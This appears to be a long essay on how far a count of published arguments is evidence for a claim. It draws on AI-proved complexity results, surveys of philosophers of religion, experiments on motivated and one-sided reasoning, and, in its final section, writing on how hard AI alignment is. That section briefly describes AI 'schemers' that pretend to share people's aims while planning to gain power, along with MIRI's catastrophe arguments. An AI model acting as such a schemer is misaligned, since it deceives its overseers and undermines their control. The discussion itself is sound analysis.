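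The figures don't support the idea that AI systems mainly excel at finding counterexamples. They also give a starting point for judging a famous conjecture. If about a fifth to a quarter of resolved problems end in a counterexample, it is reasonable to give the conjecture a 75% or 80% chance of being true before looking at the details. Williams's 70% for ETH was close to that, while the 99% of experts who expect P and NP to differ must be relying on more than the general record of conjectures. This starting point is only rough, because some open problems have no favoured answer and solved problems may differ from unsolved ones.

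Of the assumptions Gasarch discusses, only the Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be true. Besides ETH, he had believed two conjectures about how fast computers can solve everyday-looking problems, and Anthropic's results refuted both in October 2026. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An obvious improvement on checking every triple takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and specialists thought that nobody could lower the exponent. Anthropic lowered it to 1.9992, which saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, ignoring constants. The second concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

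This poor record is partly a selection effect. A single algorithm can refute the claim that no fast algorithm exists, but in 2016 Fortnow described the field as lacking the tools to prove strong claims of that kind. Without those tools, a conjecture like ETH could only be refuted or stay open, so any that were settled were bound to be false. This may be changing. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and the proof about multiplying tables of numbers also rules out faster methods.

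In 2019 Williams gave P ≠ NP a probability of 80% and ETH a probability of 70%. Since ETH implies P ≠ NP, refuting ETH removes 70 of those 80 percentage points. That leaves 10 for P ≠ NP and 20 for P = NP, or odds of 2 to 1 that P equals NP. But these were casual estimates, and the algorithm that refuted ETH is so far from polynomial time that the odds should move back towards P ≠ NP. According to Fortnow, the algorithm also gives nothing new for several other hard problems in NP, including the travelling salesman problem.

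Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis that the new algorithm does not contradict. A week after his post on the refutation, Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. He still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques and that AI will not come up with them on its own.

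## Philosophy of religion: when believers choose the field

A clear majority of philosophers who specialise in religion believe in God, while most other philosophers do not, and nobody has a proof that both groups accept. Specialists in P versus NP, by contrast, agree with most other computer scientists and are only more confident of the answer. Since specialists in religion presumably write most of the published arguments about God, anyone who counts those arguments needs to know why these specialists disagree with other philosophers.

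PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, has surveyed philosophers twice. In 2009, 931 philosophers from 99 departments took part. Of these, 14.6% accepted or leaned towards theism, and 72.8% accepted or leaned towards atheism. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on the second survey, which 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers completed in 2020. This time 18.9% accepted or leaned towards theism and 66.9% towards atheism. The share of theists was higher because the second survey covered a much wider range of departments. In departments comparable to those of 2009, theism fell from 14.6% to 12.5%.

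Helen De Cruz's *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018) compares the 2009 figures with three later surveys of her own, one of them with Johan De Smedt. The table adds the 2020 results.

| Survey | Philosophers of religion | Theists among them | Theists among other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, 2009 | 47 | 72.3% | 11.6% |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, 2016 | 271 | 73.1% | 23.9% |
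| De Cruz, 2017 | 119 | 60.5% | 15% |
| De Cruz, 2018 | 139 | 61.1% | none surveyed |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | 141 | 69.5% | about 15% |

Some writers quote higher figures, such as 78% for 2020, because they leave out everyone who gave an answer other than theism or atheism.

### Persuasion or self-selection

Bloggers disagreed about the first survey almost as soon as it came out. A post on What's Wrong with the World (2009) argued that philosophers of religion know the arguments for God best, so their belief is a sign that the arguments are good. *80 of specialists believe in god* (2013) argues instead that people who already believe in God choose to study religion. Bourget and Chalmers say their data do not show whether belief leads people to specialise or specialising changes their beliefs. They see a case for giving specialists' opinions extra weight mainly where specialising has changed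 those opinions.

The first reading would require a lot of persuasion. Outside the field, about 17% of the philosophers who chose a side in 2020 were theists. If philosophers of religion had started out with the same mix, about 21 of the 126 who chose a side would have begun as theists. By the time of the survey, about 98 of them were theists. Even if no believer had lost faith, 77 of those 98, or nearly four in five, would have to be converts.

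De Cruz's 2018 survey found far fewer theists who had once been atheists or agnostics, only 11 of 85 (13%). She put open-ended questions to philosophers of religion, recruited through a mailing list and blogs, and analysed 139 sets of answers. When she asked why they had taken up the subject, they could give several reasons. A religious upbringing or their own religious identity was mentioned by 44%, philosophical interest by a third, and their education by a fifth. Ten people, all Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their faith. Some of the atheists also took up the subject because of religion. One had lost her faith during an introductory philosophy course and had been trying ever since to understand what happened.

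The survey also found that 17 people had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, and 13 had gone the other way. De Cruz notes that about a third of the atheists and agnostics were former believers, while only 13% of the theists were former nonbelievers. This difference arises largely because there were so many believers to begin with, so it doesn't show that studying religion weakens faith.

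Suppose that everyone who is now a theist, atheist or agnostic began on the side they are on now unless they reported switching. Then 86 people began as believers, and 12 of them (14%) stopped believing. Another 32 began as nonbelievers, and 11 (34%) came to believe. The number of believers went from 86 to 85, so believers were already the majority before anyone switched.

The higher rate of conversion towards belief gives the persuasion reading weak support, because the survey missed anyone who lost interest in the subject along with their faith, and because a new believer has a fresh reason to take the subject up. A milder version of the persuasion reading is also possible, in which knowing the arguments helps believers keep a faith they would have lost in another field. Testing that would require asking the same questions of religious philosophers who work on something else.

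Self-selection alone can explain the 2020 figures only if theists were much keener on the subject than atheists. About 98 of the 335 theists in the survey listed philosophy of religion as a speciality, compared with about 28 of the 1,185 atheists. Theists were therefore roughly 12 times as likely to work in the field, a large difference but an unsurprising one for a subject so close to their lives. De Cruz compares them to people who play sports, who are more likely to care about the philosophy of sport.

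### Selection in the rest of philosophy

Self-selection may also make nonbelievers more common in philosophy as a whole. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay whose author came to theism through studying the arguments, makes this point in reply to people who cite the atheist majority among philosophers. Religious students who find their first philosophy courses hostile to belief may leave, while students who lean towards atheism feel at home and stay. The profession then becomes more secular, and so do its courses.

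The selection would not have to be very strong to produce the 2020 figures. If students were evenly split, atheists would need to be only about 3.5 times as likely as theists to become professional philosophers, much less than the twelvefold difference within philosophy of religion.

The PhilPapers data fit this account in one respect. Among people who took part in both surveys, Bourget and Chalmers found that the share of theists went from 10.1% to 10.7% over 11 years, and the share of atheists from 78.6% to 77.2%. Theism became rarer in comparable departments over the same period, probably because of who joined and who left rather than because professors changed their minds. But both surveys mainly cover people who already have academic posts, so the figures would be the same whether religious students left philosophy or gave up their faith because they heard good arguments against it.

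The essay also points out that most of the great philosophers from Plato to Leibniz believed in some kind of God. For much of that time, though, philosophers could face punishments far worse than losing a job for open atheism, so the historical record has a selection effect too.

### Judging the same argument

Self-selection would matter less if philosophers judged arguments the same way whatever they believed. In a 2013 study, De Cruz asked theologians and philosophers of religion to rate the strength of well-known arguments, such as the argument from beauty (for God) and the argument from evil (against). Theists rated arguments for God higher than atheists did, and arguments against God lower. A 2016 survey of 802 people by De Cruz and De Smedt also found that atheists were more favourable to arguments against God.

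This is hard to interpret, because people who find an argument strong ought to be more likely to accept its conclusion. Tobia also points out in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?* that participants in the 2013 study saw only the names of the arguments, so theists may have recalled the best version of each argument for God and a poor version of each argument against. Atheists may have done the reverse.

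Tobia therefore gave people two complete arguments that mirror each other, both about a "maximally great" being. Such a being is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, and it exists necessarily, meaning in every way the world could have been. The argument for God starts from the premise that such a being is possible, which means it exists in at least one way the world could have been. Since it exists in all of them if it exists in any, it exists in the actual world. The argument against God starts from the premise that there might be no such being, which means it is missing from at least one way the world could have been. Since a maximally great being would have to exist in all of them, nothing is maximally great.

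The two premises cannot both be true, but both arguments are valid, meaning that each conclusion follows if its premises are true. Someone can see this without any opinion about God. Tobia recruited 64 people with a background in philosophy or theology through a philosophy of religion blog, and 68% were theists. Among the theists, 88% judged the argument for God valid, but only 65% judged the mirror argument valid. The difference was not significant among atheists and agnostics.

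He also asked respondents to rate each argument's strength from 1 to 10. Theists rated the argument for God 2.4 points higher on average than the argument against. Agnostics rated it 0.4 points higher, and atheists 1.2 points lower. These ratings are less revealing than the ones for validity, because a theist already thinks a maximally great being is possible and can reasonably prefer the argument with that premise.

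The judgments of validity are harder to excuse, though the experiment was small. The argument against God takes slightly more work to follow, and with only about 20 atheists and agnostics in the sample, Tobia could not rule out that everyone finds it harder. He argues that even if one of the arguments really is better, somebody's beliefs must have interfered, because the groups disagreed about which one it was. That works well for the strength ratings but less well for validity, where only the theists showed a clear preference.

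### A diagnosis of bias

Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, think their field is too partisan, too polemical, too narrow, and too ready to judge philosophical work by religious standards. A theist could consistently say that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God but that other evidence outweighs it, yet according to Draper and Nichols, theists almost never say this. Editors who want a balanced book invite some theists and some nontheists, and assume they know which side each will take.

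They blame unconscious biases and loyalty to a religious group, and don't accuse their colleagues of deliberately writing apologetics, the defence of a faith. A philosopher who stops believing in God may lose a job at a religious college, and perhaps a marriage, while one who changes her mind about whether objects are spread out in time as well as space loses very little. Felgenhauer and Schulte's model applies here, since an author who would lose so much by changing her mind has a reason to keep searching until the arguments support her existing view.

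De Cruz's respondents give this some support. Thirty per cent worked at faith-based institutions, although some of these were little more than nominally religious. Twenty of the 139 said their religion took precedence over their philosophy. One, at a Christian college, wrote that if philosophy led him to contradict the plain reading of Scripture, he would "redo [his] sums". Readers of his published work cannot know how often he has done so.

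De Cruz nevertheless thinks prejudice is a smaller problem than critics suppose, because only 18% of her respondents reported little or no change in their beliefs. That figure understates the problem, because another 17% said their beliefs had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and a biased search for supporting arguments would feel the same way to the person doing it.

Draper and Nichols reply to the claim that all philosophy starts from some perspective by distinguishing a broad tradition of inquiry from the outlook of one sect. When told that every area of philosophy is equally biased, they respond that objections to a theory of knowledge rarely upset anyone, whereas many believers feel about God as they do about a parent. Their evidence for this comes mostly from experiments on people who are not philosophers. They don't measure the field's symptoms but assume most readers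 will recognise them, and they admit they cannot say whether their nonreligious colleagues do any better.

Another objection is that bias may be good for the field because strong feelings lead to original and sophisticated arguments. Draper and Nichols doubt that passion produces better arguments than a calm search for the truth does. If the objection is correct, the number of arguments is even weaker evidence, because the side that cares more would publish more whether or not it was right.

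### What the split does to a count

The effort model from the first section gives a rough idea of how self-selection affects the count. Suppose each of the 98 theists and 28 atheists in the 2020 survey puts in one unit of search effort, and use the invented rates of 0.2 arguments per unit for the true side and 0.1 for the false side. If God exists, theists should find about 20 arguments and atheists about 3, a lead of about 17 for theism. If God does not exist, theists should find about 10 and atheists about 6, so theism should still lead by about 4. A lead of 10 would leave the reader's odds almost unchanged.

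That calculation leaves out philosophers outside the field, where atheists outnumber theists by about 1,157 to 237. Nobody knows how much effort these philosophers spend on the question compared with specialists, but if each spent 8% as much, the two sides' total efforts would be equal, and a lead of 10 would favour theism by about 1,000 to 1.

Self-selection can also affect which answers get any arguments. Most of the literature compares Christian theism, or theism in general, with atheism. De Cruz complains that it neglects alternatives such as pantheism, which identifies God with the universe, and deism, whose God creates the world and then leaves it alone. Draper and Nichols make the same complaint. De Cruz compares the situation to that of a reader who picks the best of three answers in a puzzle book with missing pages, then finds an undamaged copy that lists 30. She considers this neglect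 a better reason for philosophers of religion to lower their confidence than self-selection or prejudice. The neglected alternatives also affect how to count arguments, since an argument that something designed the universe supports deism as well as Christianity.

### Why the people who stay agree

Believers could come to dominate a field even if nobody began with a preference. The economist Philip Trammell describes how this can happen with any unusual claim that rests on a long argument. His examples are the claims that Sikhism is true and that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money. People who find the first part of the argument unconvincing lose interest and leave, while the rest go on to the next part. How convincing a person finds each part depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance.

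Suppose 1,000 people start on an argument with five steps, and a fifth of those who hear each step reject it and leave.

| Step | Hear it | Reject it and leave | Accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 410 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 328 |

About 328 people accept the conclusion, and the other 672 reject it. Yet four-fifths of the people who heard each step found nothing wrong with it. Believers can therefore tell any critic, truthfully, that most people who considered the step she rejects disagree with her. They can add that most critics have not studied the whole case, since only 82 of the 672 heard the last step.

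All 328 people who know the whole argument accept it, because anyone who was going to disagree has already left. They would be just as unanimous if the third step contained a fatal mistake. If they become the field's experts and write its books, a reader will find hundreds of informed supporters and almost no informed critics. Much of the published criticism will come from people who stopped at the first or second step, so it will look poor, and its poor quality is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

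If all 1,000 people had to hear all five steps, and their reactions to the steps were independent, 328 would still accept the conclusion. But the other 672 would also know the whole argument, and would outnumber the believers two to one among those who knew it. They would have about 1,000 objections between them, including some to the later steps.

One objection to Trammell's account is that people should be less likely to leave at a sound step. Suppose 10% of hearers reject a sound step and 50% reject an unsound one. If all five steps are sound, 590 of the 1,000 reach the end. If one is unsound, 328 do, the same number as in the table. If a randomly chosen hearer accepts the claim, that is then evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. But everyone who reaches the end agrees in both cases, so their agreement still has a likelihood ratio of 1.

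The objection does suggest that a reader should look at what share of people get to the end of an argument and where the others stop. Heavy losses at a single step suggest that something is wrong with it, whereas steady losses of a fifth at each step may be due to chance. But people who give up on an argument seldom publish the fact.

Another objection is that people often arrive at flawed views through bias rather than chance. If Trammell's believers had just been lucky or unlucky in their reactions, they would be as open to a new objection as anyone else. A sixth step as doubtful as the others would lose about 66 of the 328. Most people expect committed believers to be much harder to persuade than that. Believers in one conspiracy theory also tend to believe in others, which independent errors would not explain.

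Bias and dropping out can work together, and small differences then compound quickly. Suppose becoming a philosopher of religion takes five decisions, such as choosing a course, a degree and a thesis topic. Theists would end up 12 times as likely as atheists to enter the field if they were about 1.6 times as likely to continue at each decision. No single supervisor or hiring committee would see much difference between the two groups.

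## Experiments on how people search for arguments and count them

The believers Trammell describes reached their views partly by luck, so a new objection should move them as easily as it moves anyone else. People in experiments are less even-handed. They keep searching while the evidence is unwelcome and stop once they find evidence they like, which affects the arguments that authors publish. Psychologists have also tested how well readers interpret the number of published arguments.

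### Stopping when the answer suits

Motivated search means looking harder for reasons that support the side one prefers, and stopping sooner when looking for reasons on the other side. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked people to compare the intelligence of two students by turning over cards with information about them. According to Decision Science News, participants who liked a student searched for something nice to say about him, while those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day". Ditto and Lopez also gave people a sham medical test. Participants who got bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it.

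Edwards and Smith (1996) found that when an argument conflicted with people's beliefs, they spent longer on it, thought of more objections to it and judged it weaker.

In studies of everyday reasoning in the 1980s, David Perkins asked people to list reasons on both sides of public questions, such as whether more money would improve schools. They listed more for their own side. When he pressed them, they could think of more reasons for the other side, so they had stopped before they ran out. People with higher IQs listed more reasons for their own side but hardly any more for the other. A side that attracts clever supporters will therefore probably have a longer list of arguments, even if it is wrong.

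Ziva Kunda's review *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) concludes that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. If false claims are harder to justify than true ones, some motivated authors will fail to justify them and publish nothing, so the number of published arguments is still some evidence of which side is right.

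### Fair steps to a lopsided stock of arguments

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Both groups became more confident of what they already believed. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that each step towards this result can be reasonable, even though the result looks like stubbornness.

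Kelly points out that people in such experiments study unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, and many of the flaws they find are real. He imagines Cebes, a character from Plato, who doubts that people have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. If Cebes rejects the argument just because he disbelieves its conclusion, he is reasoning badly. But if his disbelief makes him listen carefully and notice that Socrates has used a word in two senses, his objection is as good as it would be from someone who had hoped Socrates was right.

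People also look harder for alternative explanations when they doubt the first one. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour without it. A person who believes in deterrence already has an explanation and moves on. A doubter looks for another and may find one, such as the neighbour having more young men. She is then right to treat the figures as weaker evidence for deterrence, because how strongly they support one explanation depends on which others she knows about. Kelly adds that scientists also work hardest on results that conflict with an accepted theory, and few people call that irrational.

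One objection is that the order in which people read the evidence shouldn't affect what they conclude. Someone who reads a favourable study first will look for flaws in the unfavourable one, and would have reached the opposite view if she had read them in the reverse order. Kelly replies that the order changes what evidence she has, because her evidence includes the rival explanations she has thought of.

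He still thinks the result is biased. Someone who has never heard of this tendency can reasonably trust the arguments she has. Once she learns of it, she should be less confident of any long-held view, because holding it has probably skewed the arguments she knows in its favour. An author who has defended one side for twenty years could honestly check every argument on her list and find no flaws, and the list would still favour her side.

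### Why a group needs people on both sides

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber take a more hopeful view of the same bias. They argued in 2011 that people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them. If so, a one-sided search is an efficient division of labour, because each person looks for reasons on one side and opponents, who are motivated to find flaws, check them.

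Their best evidence comes from a logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of small groups. The puzzle suits groups unusually well because anyone who sees the answer can demonstrate it to the rest, which isn't possible in disputes about God or the death penalty.

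The group also needs members who disagree. Suppose 50 studies support A, 50 support B, and every one has a real flaw. Each member finds the flaw in 80% of the studies that go against her view and 20% of those that support it. The members search independently and tell one another about every flaw they find.

| Who examines the studies | Studies for A with no known flaw | Studies for B with no known flaw |
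|---|---|---|
| One supporter of A | 40 | 10 |
| Three supporters of A | 26 | 0.4 |
| Three supporters of A and one of B | 5 | 0.3 |
| Three supporters of each | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One supporter of A ends up with four times as many apparently sound studies for A as for B. Adding two like-minded colleagues raises the ratio to 64 to 1, even though all their criticisms are correct. Adding one opponent helps a lot, because the group then knows of about 95 of the 100 flaws, but the surviving studies still favour A by 16 to 1. The imbalance disappears only when both sides have the same number of people. More discussion can make the surviving arguments less representative when most of a field's critics have left.

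### Nine arguments or three

Readers who lack the time or knowledge to judge a list of arguments can still see how long it is. The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a cigarette advertisement headlined "20 reasons why Calboros are best". A teenage non-smoker may briefly think better of the brand just because there seem to be many arguments for it.

In 1984 they tested this on students with a proposal to make everyone pass a comprehensive exam in their final year. Some students read three arguments for the exam and others nine, and the arguments were either strong or weak. Half the students believed that the exam might affect them personally. Those who thought it wouldn't were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Those who thought it might responded to quality, so a longer list persuaded them more only if the arguments were strong.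 Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite the result as evidence that some people follow a rule of thumb that longer messages are more convincing.

Petty and Cacioppo counted arguments as strong if people had mostly favourable thoughts when they read them. Involved readers therefore preferred the arguments that people tend to find persuasive, which may not be the soundest ones. According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), many later studies that reused their materials confirmed that strong arguments persuade involved readers more than weak ones do.

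The effect of the number of arguments alone is less certain. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had found almost the opposite. Involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, while uninvolved readers were swayed by whether they liked the person arguing, not by the number of arguments. The two results may differ because uninvolved readers use whatever shortcut is most obvious, and Chaiken's readers had a likeable or unlikeable person to go by.

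A 1987 experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, again compared nine arguments with three. To make some of the students care, the researchers let them vote on questions for their own final exam. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement had a significant effect. The mention of an exam may have made everyone read carefully, and the arguments were of middling quality, so this was not a close repeat of the 1984 study. Together, the three experiments show that number alone sometimes sways some readers, but not how common this is.

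### Hearing one side of a lawsuit

The students in those experiments had no particular reason to think about the other side. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky made it as obvious as they could that a side was missing. They gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a union official was suing a drugstore for false arrest after its manager had him handcuffed for talking to employees on the shop floor. Some students read only the plaintiff's arguments, some only the defendant's, and some both. All then guessed how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly reminded those who had read only one side that the jurors knew more than they did.

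The arguments added no facts to the background summary, which everybody read. A careful reader could have guessed most of what the other side would say. In a later experiment, 203 students watched films of actors delivering longer versions of two of the cases.

| Arguments the students had | Average guess, six written cases | Average guess, two filmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 votes | 12.6 votes |
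| Both sides | 11.3 votes | 9.9 votes |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 votes | 7.7 votes |

In both experiments, students leaned towards the side they had heard and were slightly more confident in their answers. When asked for a range that they were 90% confident contained the true number of votes, students who had read one side of the written cases gave ranges averaging 10.4 votes, compared with 11.1 for those who had read both. The one-sided readers should have given wider ranges, because they didn't know the other side's arguments. Arguments from a single side are consistent with each other, and people seem to mistake this consistency for strength. The bias was largest when both sides had good arguments, which is also when a one-sided literature can do the most harm.

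Asking people about the missing arguments removed more than half of the bias. In the last experiment, 149 students each read the plaintiff's side of one case and the defendant's side of another. Before guessing the votes, half of them had to say whether they expected the missing arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Among students who were not asked, guesses made after reading the plaintiff's side and after reading the defendant's side were 7.1 votes apart. Among those who were asked, the gap was 2.7. The students who were asked expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker on average, so the others had probably failed to think about it, rather than thought about it and dismissed it.

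### Numbers that people know they cannot see

Legal arguments have no agreed weight, so it is hard to say exactly how far a reader should correct for missing ones. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, used numbers instead of arguments. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as the guess. It added some from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on the instructions before starting.

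In one round, a typical participant saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two more numbers were hidden. Both had to be below 100, so each was 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70. Counting each as 70 brings the average of all six numbers to 110, which is the best estimate. The participants' median answer was 120, while the median was 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number.

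Enke scored each answer from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for averaging only the visible numbers. The mean was about 0.5, but few people corrected halfway. About half of the participants followed a consistent method, and 87% of these either corrected fully or did not correct at all. The mistake cut expected earnings on the estimates from €10.32 to €6.33. Practice rounds in which participants learned the true average and what they would have earned did not reduce the mistake.

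Most participants could do the arithmetic. When Enke asked for the expected average of numbers known to be above or below 100, almost 80% answered correctly. In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct for, but many people still averaged only the visible ones. They made more mistakes when the visible numbers were harder to add up, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to work out. Enke concludes that many people never thought of the hidden numbers. A one-line hint to pay attention to them lowered the mean score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

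An earlier working paper with the same title (Enke 2017) had reported experiments with the same split, in which some participants corrected fully and others not at all. Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer showed in 2009 that the error extends beyond abstract puzzles to investing. Investment companies tend to advertise their best-performing funds, and both novices and experienced investors took the advertised results as typical unless the selection was made clear to them.

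These people fell far short of the ideal reader of filtered reports, who assumes the worst about whatever an advocate leaves out. They had every fact they needed to correct for the selection but made only about half of the correction.

### Arguments about AI shown to the public

The arguments in a real dispute are harder to follow than six numbers, so people's answers are noisier. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. The average answer was 24% and the median 11%. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated it and answered the question again.

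In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. If that means percentage points, people treated a typical argument as very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. The rise may also be due to chance. Of the people who changed their estimate, 100 raised it and 75 lowered it. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 7% of the time.

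One of the eleven arguments was a control unrelated to danger, which said that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising participants' estimates but third from the top in how compelling they found it. Participants may have meant that it was a good argument about music, in which case the ratings are weak evidence about AI risk. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

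The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". Many participants had started with a higher figure, so they may simply have moved towards 5%.

Counterarguments had a clearer effect. In the first poll, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. Such an uneven split would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, the average estimate rose. The first poll had only 40 people, and the researchers describe the project as small and scrappy. It also didn't vary the number of arguments for one side, so it can't show whether people would have changed their estimates more after reading ten arguments.

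### Using a count without asking how it arose

A reader who is swayed by a long list isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the effort model, having more arguments is good evidence for a side if both sides searched equally hard and the truth is easier to argue for. In Petty and Cacioppo's experiment, the number of arguments had a likelihood ratio of 1, because the experimenters decided in advance whether each student would see three or nine. But the students didn't know that, and in ordinary life a long list may well reflect a better case. Brenner and Enke found a more serious error, in which people know how the information reached them but don't use that knowledge.

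If readers of a real literature divide as Enke's participants did, they could disagree sharply about the same count. Take the earlier example of ten arguments for A and two for B, where A's supporters searched ten times as hard. A reader who ignores the difference in effort gets 256 to 1 for A, and one who allows for it gets 32 to 1 for B. These two readers could agree about each of the twelve arguments and still reach opposite conclusions. Learning each other's conclusions might not help much. In Enke's earlier experiments, participants who saw the estimates of two others with the same information mostly kept their own.

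The simplest remedy in these experiments was to prompt people to think about what was missing before they formed an opinion. A reader of a one-sided literature could do the same by asking how many arguments the smaller side would have if it had as many authors as the larger side. This would probably help her less than it helped Enke's participants, because they could calculate what the hidden numbers were likely to be, while she has to guess how many arguments nobody has written and how good they would have been.

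## Writing on alignment difficulty: what is counted and who writes it

Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its makers intend. A reader who looks up how hard this is will mostly find long arguments that it is hard. The dispute is mainly about superintelligence, meaning future systems that outperform people at almost every mental task. The arguments on each side are hard to count because many of them support a different claim or repeat one another.

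### Hard, near and catastrophic

Many writers who think alignment is hard also argue that powerful AI is near and that it will cause a catastrophe. *The Problem*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Yudkowsky, published in February 2025, argues for all three. It argues in five numbered sections that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, that these will probably be the wrong goals, that pursuing them would be lethal, and that governments can still prevent this by halting development. Only the third section is about how hard alignment is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively.

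People can accept one of these claims without the others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of those asked about the worry that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, 57% thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI. Yet the median respondent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at only 5%, and the combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task did not reach 50% until 2047.

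A person can also expect a catastrophe and still think alignment is achievable. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Arguments about careless companies, like arguments about terrorists who use AI to make weapons, should be counted as arguments that a catastrophe is likely, but not that alignment is difficult.

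The phrase "counting argument" can also confuse a newcomer, because in this field it means an argument that compares numbers of possibilities, not a count of published arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the pattern: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Such an argument adds only one to a count of published arguments, however many possibilities it mentions. MIRI, for example, compares the possible goals of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, most of which lose, because most possible goals are incompatible with human life. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject a similar argument that AI systems will probably become schemers, which pretend to share people's aims while planning to gain power.

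### Forums, journals and newspapers

The imbalance depends on where the reader counts. On specialist forums such as LessWrong, most of the long arguments are for the view that alignment is hard. Nobody seems to have published a tally, so any estimate of the imbalance rests on impression.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any scholarly publications that systematically argue against the idea that AI threatens human existence. They name one exception, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Sceptics are common, however, in the press, on blogs and on social media.

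Swoboda and colleagues took three popular sceptical arguments from these sources and set each out as premises and a conclusion. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. The second is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, so working on those failings is enough. The third is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous system, from not building it to switching it off.

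None of these is an argument that alignment is easy. The one about chances to stop even includes the concession, for the sake of discussion, that a superintelligence could have goals that conflict with human values. A careful reader counting arguments about alignment difficulty would therefore count none of them, but a less careful one might add all three to the optimists' side.

The paper is also hard to count because Swoboda and colleagues reject the arguments they present. Someone counting papers would put it on the worried side, though its arguments might be counted for the other side. Swoboda and colleagues found the claim about distraction largely unsupported, thought research on extinction would still be needed even if people worked on human failings, and doubted that people could stop a superintelligence once it existed. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute,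 which published a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

Some sceptics in the press address alignment, but briefly. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told *El País* in 2024 that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Whether one sentence in an interview counts as an argument depends on how much reasoning the reader requires. A strict requirement lowers the sceptics' count more than the other side's, because so much of the sceptics' case is in interviews and opinion pieces.

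### Why alignment might be hard

MIRI argues that developers "grow" modern AI systems instead of designing them. They adjust a neural network until it behaves well in training, but they cannot choose its goals directly or identify them afterwards. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat its trainer. The tiger learns what results its behaviour brings, but doesn't learn to care whether the trainer lives.

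MIRI's other main example is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. It gave them a taste for sweet and fatty foods, which helped them do that until people invented junk food. MIRI expects AI training to produce similarly unreliable substitutes for the goals developers want.

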